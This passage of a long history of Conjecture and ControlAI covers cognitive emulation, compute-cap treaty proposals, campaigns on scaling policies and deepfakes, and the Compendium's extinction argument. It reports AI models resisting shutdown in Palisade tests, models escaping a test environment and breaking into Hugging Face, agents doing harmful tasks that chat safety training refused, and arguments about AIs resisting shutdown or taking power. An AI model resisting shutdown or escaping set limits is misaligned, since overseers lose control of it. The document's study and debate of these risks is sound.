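6. A person looks at the form and the explanation and decides whether to place the order.

A person can tell before running this system that it will never place an order, recommend a supplier outside the three, or go over budget according to the figures it has recorded. A human clerk could take over any step and the other steps would work as before, as the founders' replacement test requires.

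The system can still be wrong. Suppose supplier A's prices exclude a 20 per cent sales tax that the form has no space for. The number 72 appears in the email, so the check in step 2 passes, and the company gets a bill for £35,640. A tired clerk might make the same mistake. The log shows where the system's error happened, so the designers can add a line for tax, whereas the user of an end-to-end model would have to guess what went wrong.

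The plan depended on harder tasks, such as working out whether a training method makes a model deceptive. The researcher has to think of an explanation, invent an experiment that could refute it, and judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. No form exists for these steps, so a language model would have to do them, and the ordinary code around it would do little more than pass its output along. The share of Magic therefore grows with the difficulty of the task, unless somebody finds a way to write down how good researchers think. That was the whole research problem, and the proposal contains nothing about how Conjecture meant to approach it.

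### Objections

Readers noticed the gap immediately. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that if people could act on the instruction "make non-magical, humanlike systems", there would not be much of an alignment problem left. Another asked for a single concrete line of research. Two LessWrong users, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, spent a few hours on the proposal with a third reader and published a list of questions, starting with what the building blocks were and whether anyone had ever built a powerful system from parts that people could understand. Another post, *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation proposal*, appeared on the Alignment Forum. Conjecture's secrecy made these questions hard to settle, since the founders had asked everyone else to take any method they had on trust.

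The most serious technical worry was that humanlike systems made from language models would inherit the models' opacity. One commenter pointed out that dividing a system into parts doesn't make the parts understandable, and that a plan the system outputs doesn't show how it reached that plan. A language model can write a sensible chain of reasons that had little to do with its answer. Another reader guessed that Conjecture intended to use interpretability research to explain the components bit by bit until little Magic remained. The reader liked the idea but knew only one relevant result in any depth, a paper arguing that language models learn from examples in a prompt by a process like gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. The match was clear only for single-layer linear models, which are very different from the models people use. Conjecture had also lost many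 of its interpretability researchers, which left it poorly equipped to extend the result to those models.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience defended the idea on different grounds, pointing out that people can inspect every weight in an artificial system, edit it, erase its memory and run it through the same situation thousands of times, none of which they can do to a human being. This helps with testing and control, but Leahy and Alfour were claiming more than that. Developers have the same access to the opaque models that CoEms were supposed to replace, and it has not let them predict what those models will do.

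Other readers doubted that the method could compete. One compared it to the AI that people tried to build before deep learning, which worked poorly until researchers accepted Magic. Long chains of parts can also be unreliable. If each of 20 steps is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 67 per cent of the time. It therefore needs good checks between the steps, which are hard to write for anything less definite than a price. A reader who thought the project had come seven years too late got the reply that a rival team had joined the race to sequence the human genome about seven years after it began, used a different technique, and finished at about the same time. The comparison is too favourable to Conjecture, because the rival team had a faster method, while Leahy and Alfour had said that theirs was slower.

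After the announcement, one commenter thought less of Conjecture's prospects. The commenter argued that a small organisation does the most good by producing work that others can use, as Conjecture had with interpretability, whereas CoEm would matter only if it succeeded spectacularly. Someone replied that alignment needs proposals that are very different from the rest and not obviously bad, even if most of them fail. The later spread of sparse autoencoders supports the first commenter, because other laboratories could adopt that method without the rest of Conjecture's programme.

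The founders had named several people and organisations with similar ideas, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, the research organisation Ought, MIRI and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had suggested building capable systems out of many copies of a weaker, trusted assistant, each answering a small part of a question, and Ought had tested the principle with human participants. Like CoEm, these proposals assume that difficult thinking can be divided into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and Alfour also discussed the main reasons for their disagreement about alignment in one of the debates that Miotti posted. Leahy and Alfour did not address that discussion in the proposal and mentioned Christiano only in the list of predecessors.

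Several objections were about people and institutions rather than engineering. Leahy and Alfour had written that people have a lot of experience building systems that are broadly safe and beneficial at human levels of ability. A reader asked how they could believe this when they were keeping their research secret because of a reckless race among human-run companies. Another answered that human institutions are not very good at safety but have improved, and that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. A third thought that adding humanlike minds to an unchanged economy would only give more power to whatever was driving the race.

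The question most relevant to Conjecture's later history came from a reader who asked how a CoEm would catch on if users did not prefer it to an end-to-end model, and whether the plan was for lawmakers who understood the alignment problem to ban every system without its safeguards. The proposal contains no answer, but its premises point toward such a ban, because a slower and safer method does not prevent a catastrophe if somebody else finishes sooner with a dangerous one. Even if the method had fully succeeded technically, Conjecture would have needed either a large lead, which it had no prospect of getting, or some way to hold back its competitors. Another commenter expected governments to slow the race a little, but thought this would probably not be enough for the slowest and safest approaches.

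### Cognitive software

Conjecture kept the name and turned the idea into a product. On an undated page, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, the company contrasted its approach with what it called the risky default path, in which a developer trains a superintelligent model as a central brain, tunes it for as much generality and power as possible, adds agents that can act by themselves, and gives it open access to tools. Conjecture would instead train language models for specific, predictable tasks, build systems out of components that used those models sparingly, and automate real workflows with "reliable AI macros". A macro is a saved sequence of steps that a program can repeat on demand. The company would then build up from simpler workflows to more complicated ones.

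Most of the 2023 principles survive here in a practical form. The components are separate, language models do as little as possible, and each model has a narrow job. Staying within the human range has become a promise of predictability, which business customers have reason to want even if they don't believe in extinction risk. Conjecture still told visitors that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a decade, with no known way to make it safe. In principle, this combination could have brought the safety work and the revenue together, as the founders had hoped in 2022 that products would.

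On 2 December 2024 Conjecture published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which it described as an overview of its approach and its "build path towards a good future". The roadmap's plan for 2025 and beyond had the headings carcinogenic complexity, software senescence and cognitive provenance. The first two compare software to a body that develops tumours and grows old. Cognitive provenance seems to mean a record of where each piece of reasoning came from, like the log in the chairs example.

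By then Conjecture was making broad claims for cognitive emulation. It described people as using intuition inside "cognitive algorithms" to form ideas and carry out tasks, and society as consisting entirely of these patterns, which its software would learn and emulate. If that is right, automating office workflows is a start on automating thought in general. But office workflows are the part of human thinking that people have already written down, in forms, manuals and job descriptions, so automating them is weak evidence that anyone can write down the rest.

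Conjecture seems never to have published the measurements that would have tested its central claims. It could have replaced the human workers in a process and compared the results over many cases, as its own test required. It could have listed in advance what a system would be unable to do and paid outsiders to prove the list wrong. It could have swapped the language model in a workflow for a much weaker one to estimate how much of the performance came from Magic and how much from the structure around it. It could also have compared cost and accuracy with an end-to-end model on the same tasks, to answer readers who thought CoEm could not compete. Customers of a workflow product mostly care about that last comparison, and commercial success would not have required the other three measurements.

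The missing evidence limits any conclusion for or against cognitive emulation. Chaining language models with ordinary code is now a common way to build business software, and it often makes errors easier to find. This modestly supports the 2023 principles, although many developers adopted the practice for its cost and reliability. Nobody has shown that the method yields a general system with known limits, or that such a system could do alignment research, which were the programme's two aims. The results leave cognitive emulation untested, rather than refuted, at the level of ability where it was supposed to matter.

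### The closure

In March 2026, about 15 months after the roadmap, Leahy announced in a retrospective on his website that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He was joining ControlAI, whose campaign to ban superintelligent AI includes no technical method of its own for building a safer kind.

Someone can consistently want a ban on superintelligence and hope that bounded, humanlike systems will do useful work under it. Leahy and Alfour had already described the race for maximum generality and power as intrinsically dangerous in 2023, and had never proposed that a CoEm should become superintelligent. Whether a ban would allow such systems depends on how it defines superintelligence. A CoEm that stayed within its limits could remain legal under the UK bill, subject to any controls on precursors. Under Sanders and Casar's broader definition, which includes systems merely as capable as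 people, Conjecture's product might have been illegal if the company had fully succeeded.

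## The move into politics in 2023 and the founding of ControlAI

Conjecture's leaders were already taking their fears about AI to the public and to governments while readers were still asking what cognitive emulation would involve. Throughout 2023 the company did both technical research and political work.

### The staff survey

In April 2023, two months after Leahy and Alfour proposed cognitive emulation, Conjecture asked its employees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and when they expected AGI. Twenty-three people from several teams replied, probably most of the company, since its critics counted at least 22 employees in June.

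Maris Sala, who ran the survey for Conjecture (2023), asked two questions about risk. The first was how likely it is that people will fail to control future AI systems and that this will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 70 per cent and the mean 59 per cent. The second was how likely AI is to cause the same outcomes for any reason, including deliberate misuse. The median answer was 80 per cent and the mean 71 per cent. Nobody answered below 10 per cent to either question.

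Eighteen people also forecast when somebody would build AGI, and most put the middle of their forecast at 2030 or 2035. Sala warned that they had probably been influenced by Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, which then forecast 2031. The risk questions were also flawed because they set no time limit, and Sala guessed that people had this century in mind.

The estimates took account of safety work by Conjecture and everyone else. The typical employee therefore expected a catastrophe despite the company's own safety research, which was a reason to look for other remedies however well that research was going. The survey covers a single month, so it can't show whether the staff had become more pessimistic since 2022.

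### Leahy's public appeals

In March 2023, Leahy signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have cost the leading laboratories money. The *Statement on AI Risk*, which he signed in May, asked for no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. When Miotti argued that autumn that governments should restrain the companies, he could cite the companies' own leaders on the danger.

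The discussions of 2022 had been between specialists, but in 2023 Leahy also began to look for audiences outside the field. In early May he appeared on CNN to warn of "god-like AI". In September he spoke to the House of Lords about extinction risk, and in October he took part in a Cambridge Union debate on whether AI is an existential threat. Miotti has since claimed that he and his colleagues were essentially the first to discuss extinction risk systematically in the mainstream media. They were early, but others were doing the same. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards became chair of the British government's new taskforce on advanced AI, had written about a "race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times.

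### One laboratory and a limit on training

Conjecture was publishing policy ideas by July 2023, when Miotti proposed priorities for Hogarth's taskforce. Three longer papers followed in October and November. In the first, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that a single international institution should do all the world's advanced AI development and that governments should prohibit it elsewhere. Miotti listed Conjecture as his affiliation.

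MAGIC's researchers would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, and its member states would share the benefits. The consortium would start at about GPT-4's level of capability and try to build systems that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger systems, and otherwise it would stop and wait for new discoveries. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues listed cognitive emulation among the safer designs it might try, but conceded that such designs can't compete with opaque models trained on more and more computing power. A worldwide monopoly would have removed that competition, a problem Conjecture's own proposal had not addressed.

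The plan used training compute to decide which projects to prohibit. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. Training also depends on expensive chips, which governments can trace more easily than algorithms, since algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach in about 29 days. Most AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, which already keep track of large training runs, so governments could order the providers to refuse any run above the limit. Later, governments would also have to control the supply of chips.

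Miotti put the limit into a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), for which he drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He is the only author named on it, though a later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), credits Akash Wasil as co-author. The draft has two thresholds:

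| Training compute | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | Nothing specific to this band |
| From 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Make developers and users show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, civilian or military |

The lower threshold is so low that the thousand chips in the example would pass it in about 42 minutes. Training EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is six operations per parameter for each token (word or word fragment) of training text. Miotti's treaty would therefore have regulated a model that Leahy and his fellow volunteers had given away in 2021. Miotti described the upper threshold as around the size of ChatGPT, but outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, at roughly 20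 times that threshold. If those estimates are right, the ban on possession and use would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit gradually lets through more dangerous systems. Under the draft, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected them to lower. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that the method might stop working if advanced models became small and cheap enough, and they chose not to discuss whether governments would agree to the treaty. The treaty is weakest on enforcement. Governments would report their own chip concentrations and negotiate later over an agency to check on them, and the draft contains no penalties.

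A separate clause would prohibit AGI and superintelligence, whatever the amount of compute. This 2023 prohibition was wider than the superintelligence ban ControlAI is now known for, since it also covered AI that merely matches people across many intellectual tasks. But Miotti did not intend it to be permanent. According to the preamble, nobody should create such systems until the international community is confident that it can control them, and the new agency could lift the compute limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. Read literally, this would leave the separate ban on AGI and superintelligence in force, which can hardly have been the intention. Hausenloy and colleagues described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In 2026 Miotti wrote that it was unclear whether ControlAI's work after a worldwide ban would include looking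 for ways to develop superintelligence safely, so he has not entirely ruled out the final stage of the 2023 plan.

### The founding of ControlAI

ControlAI began in October 2023, in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. ControlAI lists Miotti alone as its founder, and its press list for that October names him as director. Some accounts call Leahy a co-founder, but he is better described as an adviser until he joined the staff in 2026.

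The two organisations were nevertheless close. In *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper for the summit, Miotti listed both ControlAI and Conjecture as his affiliations. ControlAI also included the Guardian's interview with Leahy in its press coverage. Leahy told the newspaper on 20 October that the summit risked achieving very little. He said that if people build systems that surpass humans at everything from science to manipulation and don't control those systems, "the future belongs to them, not us".

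It is less clear who paid for the new group. ControlAI does not name a founding donor in its *About Us* or in its account of the first campaign. It must have had some money, because in its first month it commissioned a YouGov poll and ran a larger campaign in London than another advocacy group that had paid for billboards there. This does not show whether Conjecture or its investors contributed.

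### The campaign against scaling policies

ControlAI's first target was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them more powerful and to add safeguards if it finds any. Anthropic and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, had proposed versions in September 2023, and the British government had put the idea on the summit's agenda.

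Miotti's main argument in *Taking control* was that scaling policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A nuclear operator has to show that a reactor is safe before running it, whereas a scaling policy lets development continue until a test shows that a model is dangerous, which is too late if the danger is extinction. The tests also could not be complete, as Leahy and Alfour had already argued in their case for boundedness. Miotti also objected that the companies enforced these policies on themselves and could drop them if they judged a competitor reckless, and that nobody yet knew what safeguards would control an AGI.

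Miotti wanted companies above the lower compute threshold to prove safety first. They might have to show, for example, that a model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He admitted that experts do not know how to provide such proof. His rule would therefore in effect have banned everything above the lower threshold until the science improved, which is much stricter than ordinary safety regulation or the audits and risk assessments in his own treaty. The objection to scaling policies still holds, since a company's inability to prove its product safe is no reason to let it proceed.

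The paper also set out a timetable in which one major country would cap training compute, governments would receive a draft treaty six months after the summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, which they did not do.

The group's public demands were milder than the treaty's ban on AGI. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that ControlAI was asking for strict limits on scaling and an international organisation focused on safety. In ControlAI's YouGov poll, 74 per cent of British respondents wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities, and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A campaigner's poll on a subject that most people have barely considered is weak evidence of what voters would insist on, but it does show that ControlAI was trying out the idea of a ban in its first weeks, while asking ministers for milder measures.

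ControlAI claims much of the credit for the result. It says that it put AI on British front pages, that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term "responsible scaling" when asked, and that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, agreeing to keep discussing how to deploy AI safely, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* Eleven of the organisations present complained that the summit had focused too much on possible future dangers, which is nearly the opposite of Leahy's complaint.

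Before the summit, Miotti had written that an "adequate" outcome would require those present to acknowledge that further development of the most powerful AI posed an extinction risk, and to agree in principle to limit scaling. The declaration fell short of that. The campaign may have helped to keep the companies' preferred term out of the text, but many other people were advising ministers, and ControlAI offers no evidence that distinguishes its influence from theirs.

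### The campaign against deepfakes

Late in 2023 ControlAI also campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, from the European Union's AI Act. Its next long campaign, from December 2023 to June 2024, was on deepfakes. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) defines these as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real ones, and excludes satire and parody. The group cited rapid growth in fake sexual images and in fraud.

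Existing British law mostly addressed people who shared such images. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* called for a ban with legal liability for production as well as distribution, including for those who make the technology. It invited MPs to attach an amendment to a bill as the quickest way to change the law. In February 2024 an open letter appeared under the same title as ControlAI's policy paper. It called on governments to make all deepfake child pornography a crime, punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and require AI companies to prevent their products from making them. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that more than 400 people had signed by 21 February, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and two former presidents of Estonia. Two days later Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the number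 above 850.

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists results that include the public support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that backed the group by name, an international coalition made up mostly of organisations outside the AI risk field, and draft bills for Britain and the United States. ControlAI does not claim that any legislature passed its ban.

The campaigns on deepfakes and extinction risk both sought to make developers legally answerable for what their systems do. A Time magazine article on Leahy linked the two issues in its headline, "To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes". A rule that makes AI companies prevent one kind of harm also gives lawmakers some practice at regulating them, and few legislators need to accept any theory about superintelligence to vote for it.

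That broad appeal has left ControlAI's leaders open to criticism, including an accusation on LessWrong of consistent deception and of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replied in 2026 that they had talked about extinction for years, and gave examples. The accusation doesn't match the group's first months, since *Taking control* mentions extinction in its title and first sentence. The following year is harder to judge, because Miotti's examples, which he called only a few of many, include none between October 2023 and October 2024, when the whole deepfake campaign took place. The 64 legislators had put their names to a ban on deepfakes, so ControlAI had to ask for their support again when it turned to superintelligence.

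## The argument of the Compendium

In autumn 2024, a few months after ControlAI's deepfake campaign ended, Miotti returned to extinction risk in *The Compendium*, a long document he wrote with Leahy, Alfour, Scammell and Shimi. They announced it on LessWrong as the "comprehensive worldview" that the discussion of AI had been missing. They wrote it for non-technical readers with no prior knowledge of AI, and asked those who disagreed to point out where the argument lost them.

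Leahy described the gap that November on a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). The idea had been his, and he had persuaded the others to join. He said that arguments about AI risk were scattered over blog posts and interviews, and that many relied on jargon or on philosophical views that most readers don't share. He also thought that few people had written plainly about the politics because many who worked on AI risk had conflicts of interest. He said he could criticise anybody because "my money doesn't really depend on anyone". This was only partly true. He and his co-founders controlled Conjecture, which left him freer to speak than an Anthropic employee would have been, but the company had outside investors and sold AI software, and a law that stopped its much larger competitors might have helped it.

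The authors called the Compendium a living document. They ran out of time to write a closing section on how their recommendations would together prevent extinction, so they published version 1 without it. Minor updates followed, mostly to correct facts and typos. One of the authors wanted a second version to suggest larger projects for readers who already knew the field.

The Compendium argues that AI developers do not understand the systems they train and have no science of intelligence that would let them predict those systems' limits. It says companies are racing to build AGI anyway, partly for ideological reasons. It also says alignment research is too slow to make AGI safe, and that the companies use this research as cover. It concludes that citizens and governments have to stop the race.

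### Grown, not written

A programmer can block spam by writing a rule that rejects any email about a lottery prize, and can later read the rule to see what it does. Developers of a language model don't write rules like this for its behaviour. They write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and they can't tell what the numbers do by reading them. Leahy therefore says that developers grow modern AI. Soares, MIRI's president, makes the same contrast in the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and he also discussed it on Clearer Thinking.

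Few researchers dispute the description. *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and two colleagues, makes a similar claim, but it isn't quite independent support because one of the four, Jason Hausenloy, had written the MAGIC proposal with Miotti.

The dispute is over what follows from this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, relying instead on experience with patients. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a dump truck is far stronger than its driver, yet runaway dump trucks are rare, and saw no reason why a powerful AI should lack a cockpit. The commenter added that developers can read and edit a model's contents, while no government can do that to a general who might stage a coup. These comparisons work only if the machine behaves in use as it did in testing. An AI agent, unlike a truck, can choose its own route to a goal, and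 may choose one its testers never thought of.

Evidence since 2024 mostly supports the Compendium on this point. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models with sparse autoencoders, but later studies found weaknesses in the method, and nobody can tell from a model's features what it will do. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, described its experiments as early evidence of models resisting shutdown, though experiments that look for resistance are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commented in his newsletter that risks once deemed theoretical were showing up in systems that companies had already deployed. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, because the victim was a real company. The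 incident doesn't prove that the models had lasting aims of their own, but it does prove that one of the world's most experienced developers failed to keep its models within a limit it had set.

### No science of intelligence

The authors dismiss most of the debate about whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience. Since nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, they argue, people have to go by the record, and on the record AI systems keep overtaking people on one test after another. When AI can do every task that a person can do on a computer, it will be able to do AI research too. From then on it would quickly reach superintelligence, and later a level at which it would be like a god compared with people. The authors thought that an AI roughly as capable as humanity might move beyond all human science in weeks or months. (Their summary also introduces AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence,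 which is a higher bar than doing what a person can do on a computer.)

The absence of a theory of what limits intelligence is a poor basis for that forecast, because it also leaves open whether a human-level system will shoot past humanity. The forecast is also in tension with the Compendium's description of current AI progress as "bottlenecked by resources, not insights", meaning that companies get better models mainly by spending more on chips and electricity. Automated researchers would mainly supply insights. Suppose a project spends four-fifths of its time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips and one-fifth on thinking. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would finish only 1.25 times as fast. AGI might get round this by discovering how to train models on far fewer chips, as human researchers have repeatedly done, so the tension isn't fatal to the argument, but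 it does make "weeks or months" a guess.

The earlier step, from doing human tasks to doing AI research, looks much stronger than it did in 2024. According to Clark, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Clark also reprinted a statement signed by, among others, the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but the signatories also called the size of the acceleration hard to predict, which is more cautious than the Compendium.

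To show what a gap in intelligence means, the authors used chess ratings. They put the odds of an average player, with a rating of 1200, against a grandmaster with a rating of 2500 at one to a million, and against the best computer, at 3600, at practically zero. The Elo system, which produces these ratings, predicts the weaker player's average score, with a draw as half a point, from the difference d between the two ratings:

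1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A rating difference of 1,300 gives odds of about 1 in 1,800. Odds of one in a million require the difference of 2,400 between the average player and the computer. The mistake doesn't affect the point, but a commenter objected to the whole comparison, arguing that chess is perfectly predictable while the world is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can ruin a forecast. That would limit what even a superintelligence could foresee, but it would not protect people very much, because armies and companies often beat their rivals in an unpredictable world by being a little quicker and better informed.

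### From superintelligence to extinction

Readers found the argument weakest at its most important step, where the Compendium compares superintelligence with humanity. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, mostly without malice, just as builders who pour concrete over an anthill have nothing against ants. The Compendium argues that an AI that reshaped the world for its own purposes could likewise destroy people through indifference, and that people would be powerless to stop it.

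One commenter argued that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since as people became more intelligent they also created zoos and nature reserves, and some are now trying to bring back the mammoth. Another asked why small differences between an AI's values and ours should do more harm as the AI becomes more powerful, given that current chatbots seem to grasp most human values. A third, who thought nobody had a detailed and convincing argument for extinction, asked the authors to admit in their summary that they didn't offer one. They replied that several readers had found this part short of detail, that technical readers had said so much more often than others, and that they were improving it.

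Other writers had long before given a reason that goes beyond the comparison with ants. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. An AI told to maximise a factory's output therefore has some reason to stop people from closing the factory, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The argument predicts behaviour like the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's experiments, although it doesn't follow that such a system would go on to kill everyone. MIRI's later book makes the case at much greater length, but a reviewer in Lawfare judged its central thesis unproven.

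The discussion on LessWrong then turned to how AI systems could take power at all. The commenter who had written about the dump truck noted that armies could overthrow most governments but rarely do. Another reader explained that coups are hard to organise because officers who receive an illegal order expect their colleagues to refuse it and report their superiors. A sceptic asked whether a billion copies of an AI model would face the same difficulty. Some thought not, because copies share the same values in a way that officers don't, and a developer can give all of them the same adjustment at once. The sceptic expected a smoother process, as an alternative to the Compendium's catastrophe, in which AI systems acquire wealth, rights and influence legally until people have little say in anything. For a campaigner, this is nearly as good a reason to stop development, since Conjecture's own staff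 survey had counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction. But the Compendium promised an argument about extinction, and the more its case rests on a gradual loss of control, the less it supports that claim.

### Why companies race

Leahy thought that the Compendium's account of the race was where it added most to what others had written. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he went through the five groups into which he and his co-authors had sorted the people behind it, and he conceded that the groups overlap:

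- Utopists think that they can bring about a wonderful future if they build AGI first. Leahy put Anthropic, many people at OpenAI and much of effective altruism in this group.
- Big Tech companies want power, and now supply most of the resources.
- Accelerationists believe that new technology is always good.
- Zealots, a small group, want AI to replace humanity. Leahy's example was a story in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, accused Elon Musk of speciesism for objecting to this.
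- Opportunists go wherever there is money, and were working on blockchains a few years earlier.

For Leahy, this showed that economics alone can't explain the race. Others put more weight on money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. *Keep the Future Human* is closer to the Compendium in its fears, but it traces a change from the idealism with which many researchers started to an industry run by very large companies that openly name productivity and profit as their motives. Leahy half agreed. He said that Big Tech was taking over from the utopists and that, because of the hype, commercial reasons now explained the race, though they hadn't at the beginning.

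Ideology therefore explains how the race began better than it explains why it continues. There is unusual agreement about how it began. For its timeline of the AGI movement, the Buddhism and AI Initiative drew on the Compendium and on a paper whose authors tend to see AGI as a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, and found that the two gave the same history.

A purely commercial race would be just as dangerous, so the Compendium's conclusion can hold without this premise. Motives matter more to the choice of remedy, because a company that only wants profit will slow down if the fines are large enough, while people who believe they are saving the world may accept the fines and carry on. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a later paper that Alfour and Miotti wrote with a colleague from each of their organisations, focuses more on predictions than on motives (Amadori, Behrens and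 colleagues). It sorts expert opinion into doctrines about what advanced AI will do. Adherents of one, the dominance doctrine, expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. Anyone who believes that has a reason to race, whether they want utopia, money or national security, and researchers can check what people have predicted more easily than what they secretly want.

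Leahy's harshest charge was that the companies were behaving like the tobacco industry by asking for more studies and committees to delay regulation. He cited a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the threat to humanity's survival, and assumed that Altman had meant jobs. In Leahy's account, Altman did not correct him. One weakness of the comparison is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which publicly warned of human extinction. No tobacco chief executive signed a comparable warning about cigarettes while selling them. Leahy argued more convincingly that anyone too worried to build AGI would leave the company or never join it, so the opinions of those who stay are weak evidence that the danger is small. The same selection applies to people who campaign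 against superintelligence, so their opinions are weak evidence that the danger is large.

Leahy argued that a chief executive who fears both AGI and losing the race should shout for help, to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper, and explain that no company can stop alone. The statement that Clark reprinted is a milder version of this appeal. Its signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and that society may need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to stop building.

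### What alignment research could deliver

The Compendium argued that coexisting with superintelligence would first require Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars of investment, and progress in fields that have resisted scientific understanding. It said that there probably wasn't enough time and that current efforts were not on track.

Part of this pessimism comes from how much the Compendium includes in alignment. It defines alignment as the ability to steer AI towards the goals, preferences and ethical principles of a person or group, and then includes the question of how cultures, religions and countries with different values could agree on what they want. If solving alignment requires settling that question, nobody will do it by any deadline. One commenter thought it needn't be settled, since developers could align an AI with a constitution that has rules for resolving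 conflicts and for amending itself, much as countries do. Another complained that the definition didn't match how the Compendium went on to use the term. Alignment is still unsolved even in the narrower sense of making AI systems do what their makers intend, and failure at this narrower task is what would lead to extinction, so the Compendium could have made its case without the question of how cultures might agree.

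They also doubted that AI could do the research for them, because people would still have to check it. If automated researchers produced 1,000 alignment proposals a week and ten experts could each assess five, 950 would go unread. A sympathetic reader agreed, and thought safety research might then turn out to be badly understaffed. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But nobody knows how to state "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem, so an AI's success with a conjecture in quantum computing is little evidence of how fast it could make alignment research trustworthy.

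The Compendium is dismissive of the work alignment researchers were doing. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The Compendium calls it another term for "whack-a-mole", in which companies train away one visible fault at a time and hide the underlying problem. A reader objected that the term covers far too many strategies for that description to fit, but some evidence in the discussion supports the Compendium. A researcher described three new papers finding that a chatbot's safety training carries over poorly when developers turn it into an agent, so a model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may do it when given the tools. Someone replied that one of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, had still refused 85 per cent of the time, and that the failures might come from not understanding consequences.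 The researcher agreed that smarter models did better but found the remaining gap worrying.

The Compendium's criticism of interpretability departs from Conjecture's original plans. In April 2022, Conjecture's founders presented interpretability and their other research on existing models as a step towards "the ultimate problem of aligning superintelligence", and promised to pursue it "without pushing the capabilities frontier". By 2024, Leahy and Alfour were describing interpretability as work that "can then be used to advance and race even faster". They also thought that it would fall short even if it succeeded, because knowing everything about a language model would not explain the larger systems that developers build from it, just as knowing everything about neurons would not explain how a company works.

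The worry about helping the competition had already been the reason for the infohazard policy, but in 2022 the founders thought a careful company could manage the risk by keeping secrets. One commenter could not see how interpretability would speed up the race at all, unless the claim was that it won the companies public trust. Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders is a fair test, since Anthropic and OpenAI both developed the method further. It has so far done so little to explain models completely that it is hard to believe it made them much more powerful. It did give both companies something to show people who were worried about safety, which fits the charge that interpretability provides cover better than the charge that it speeds up the race.

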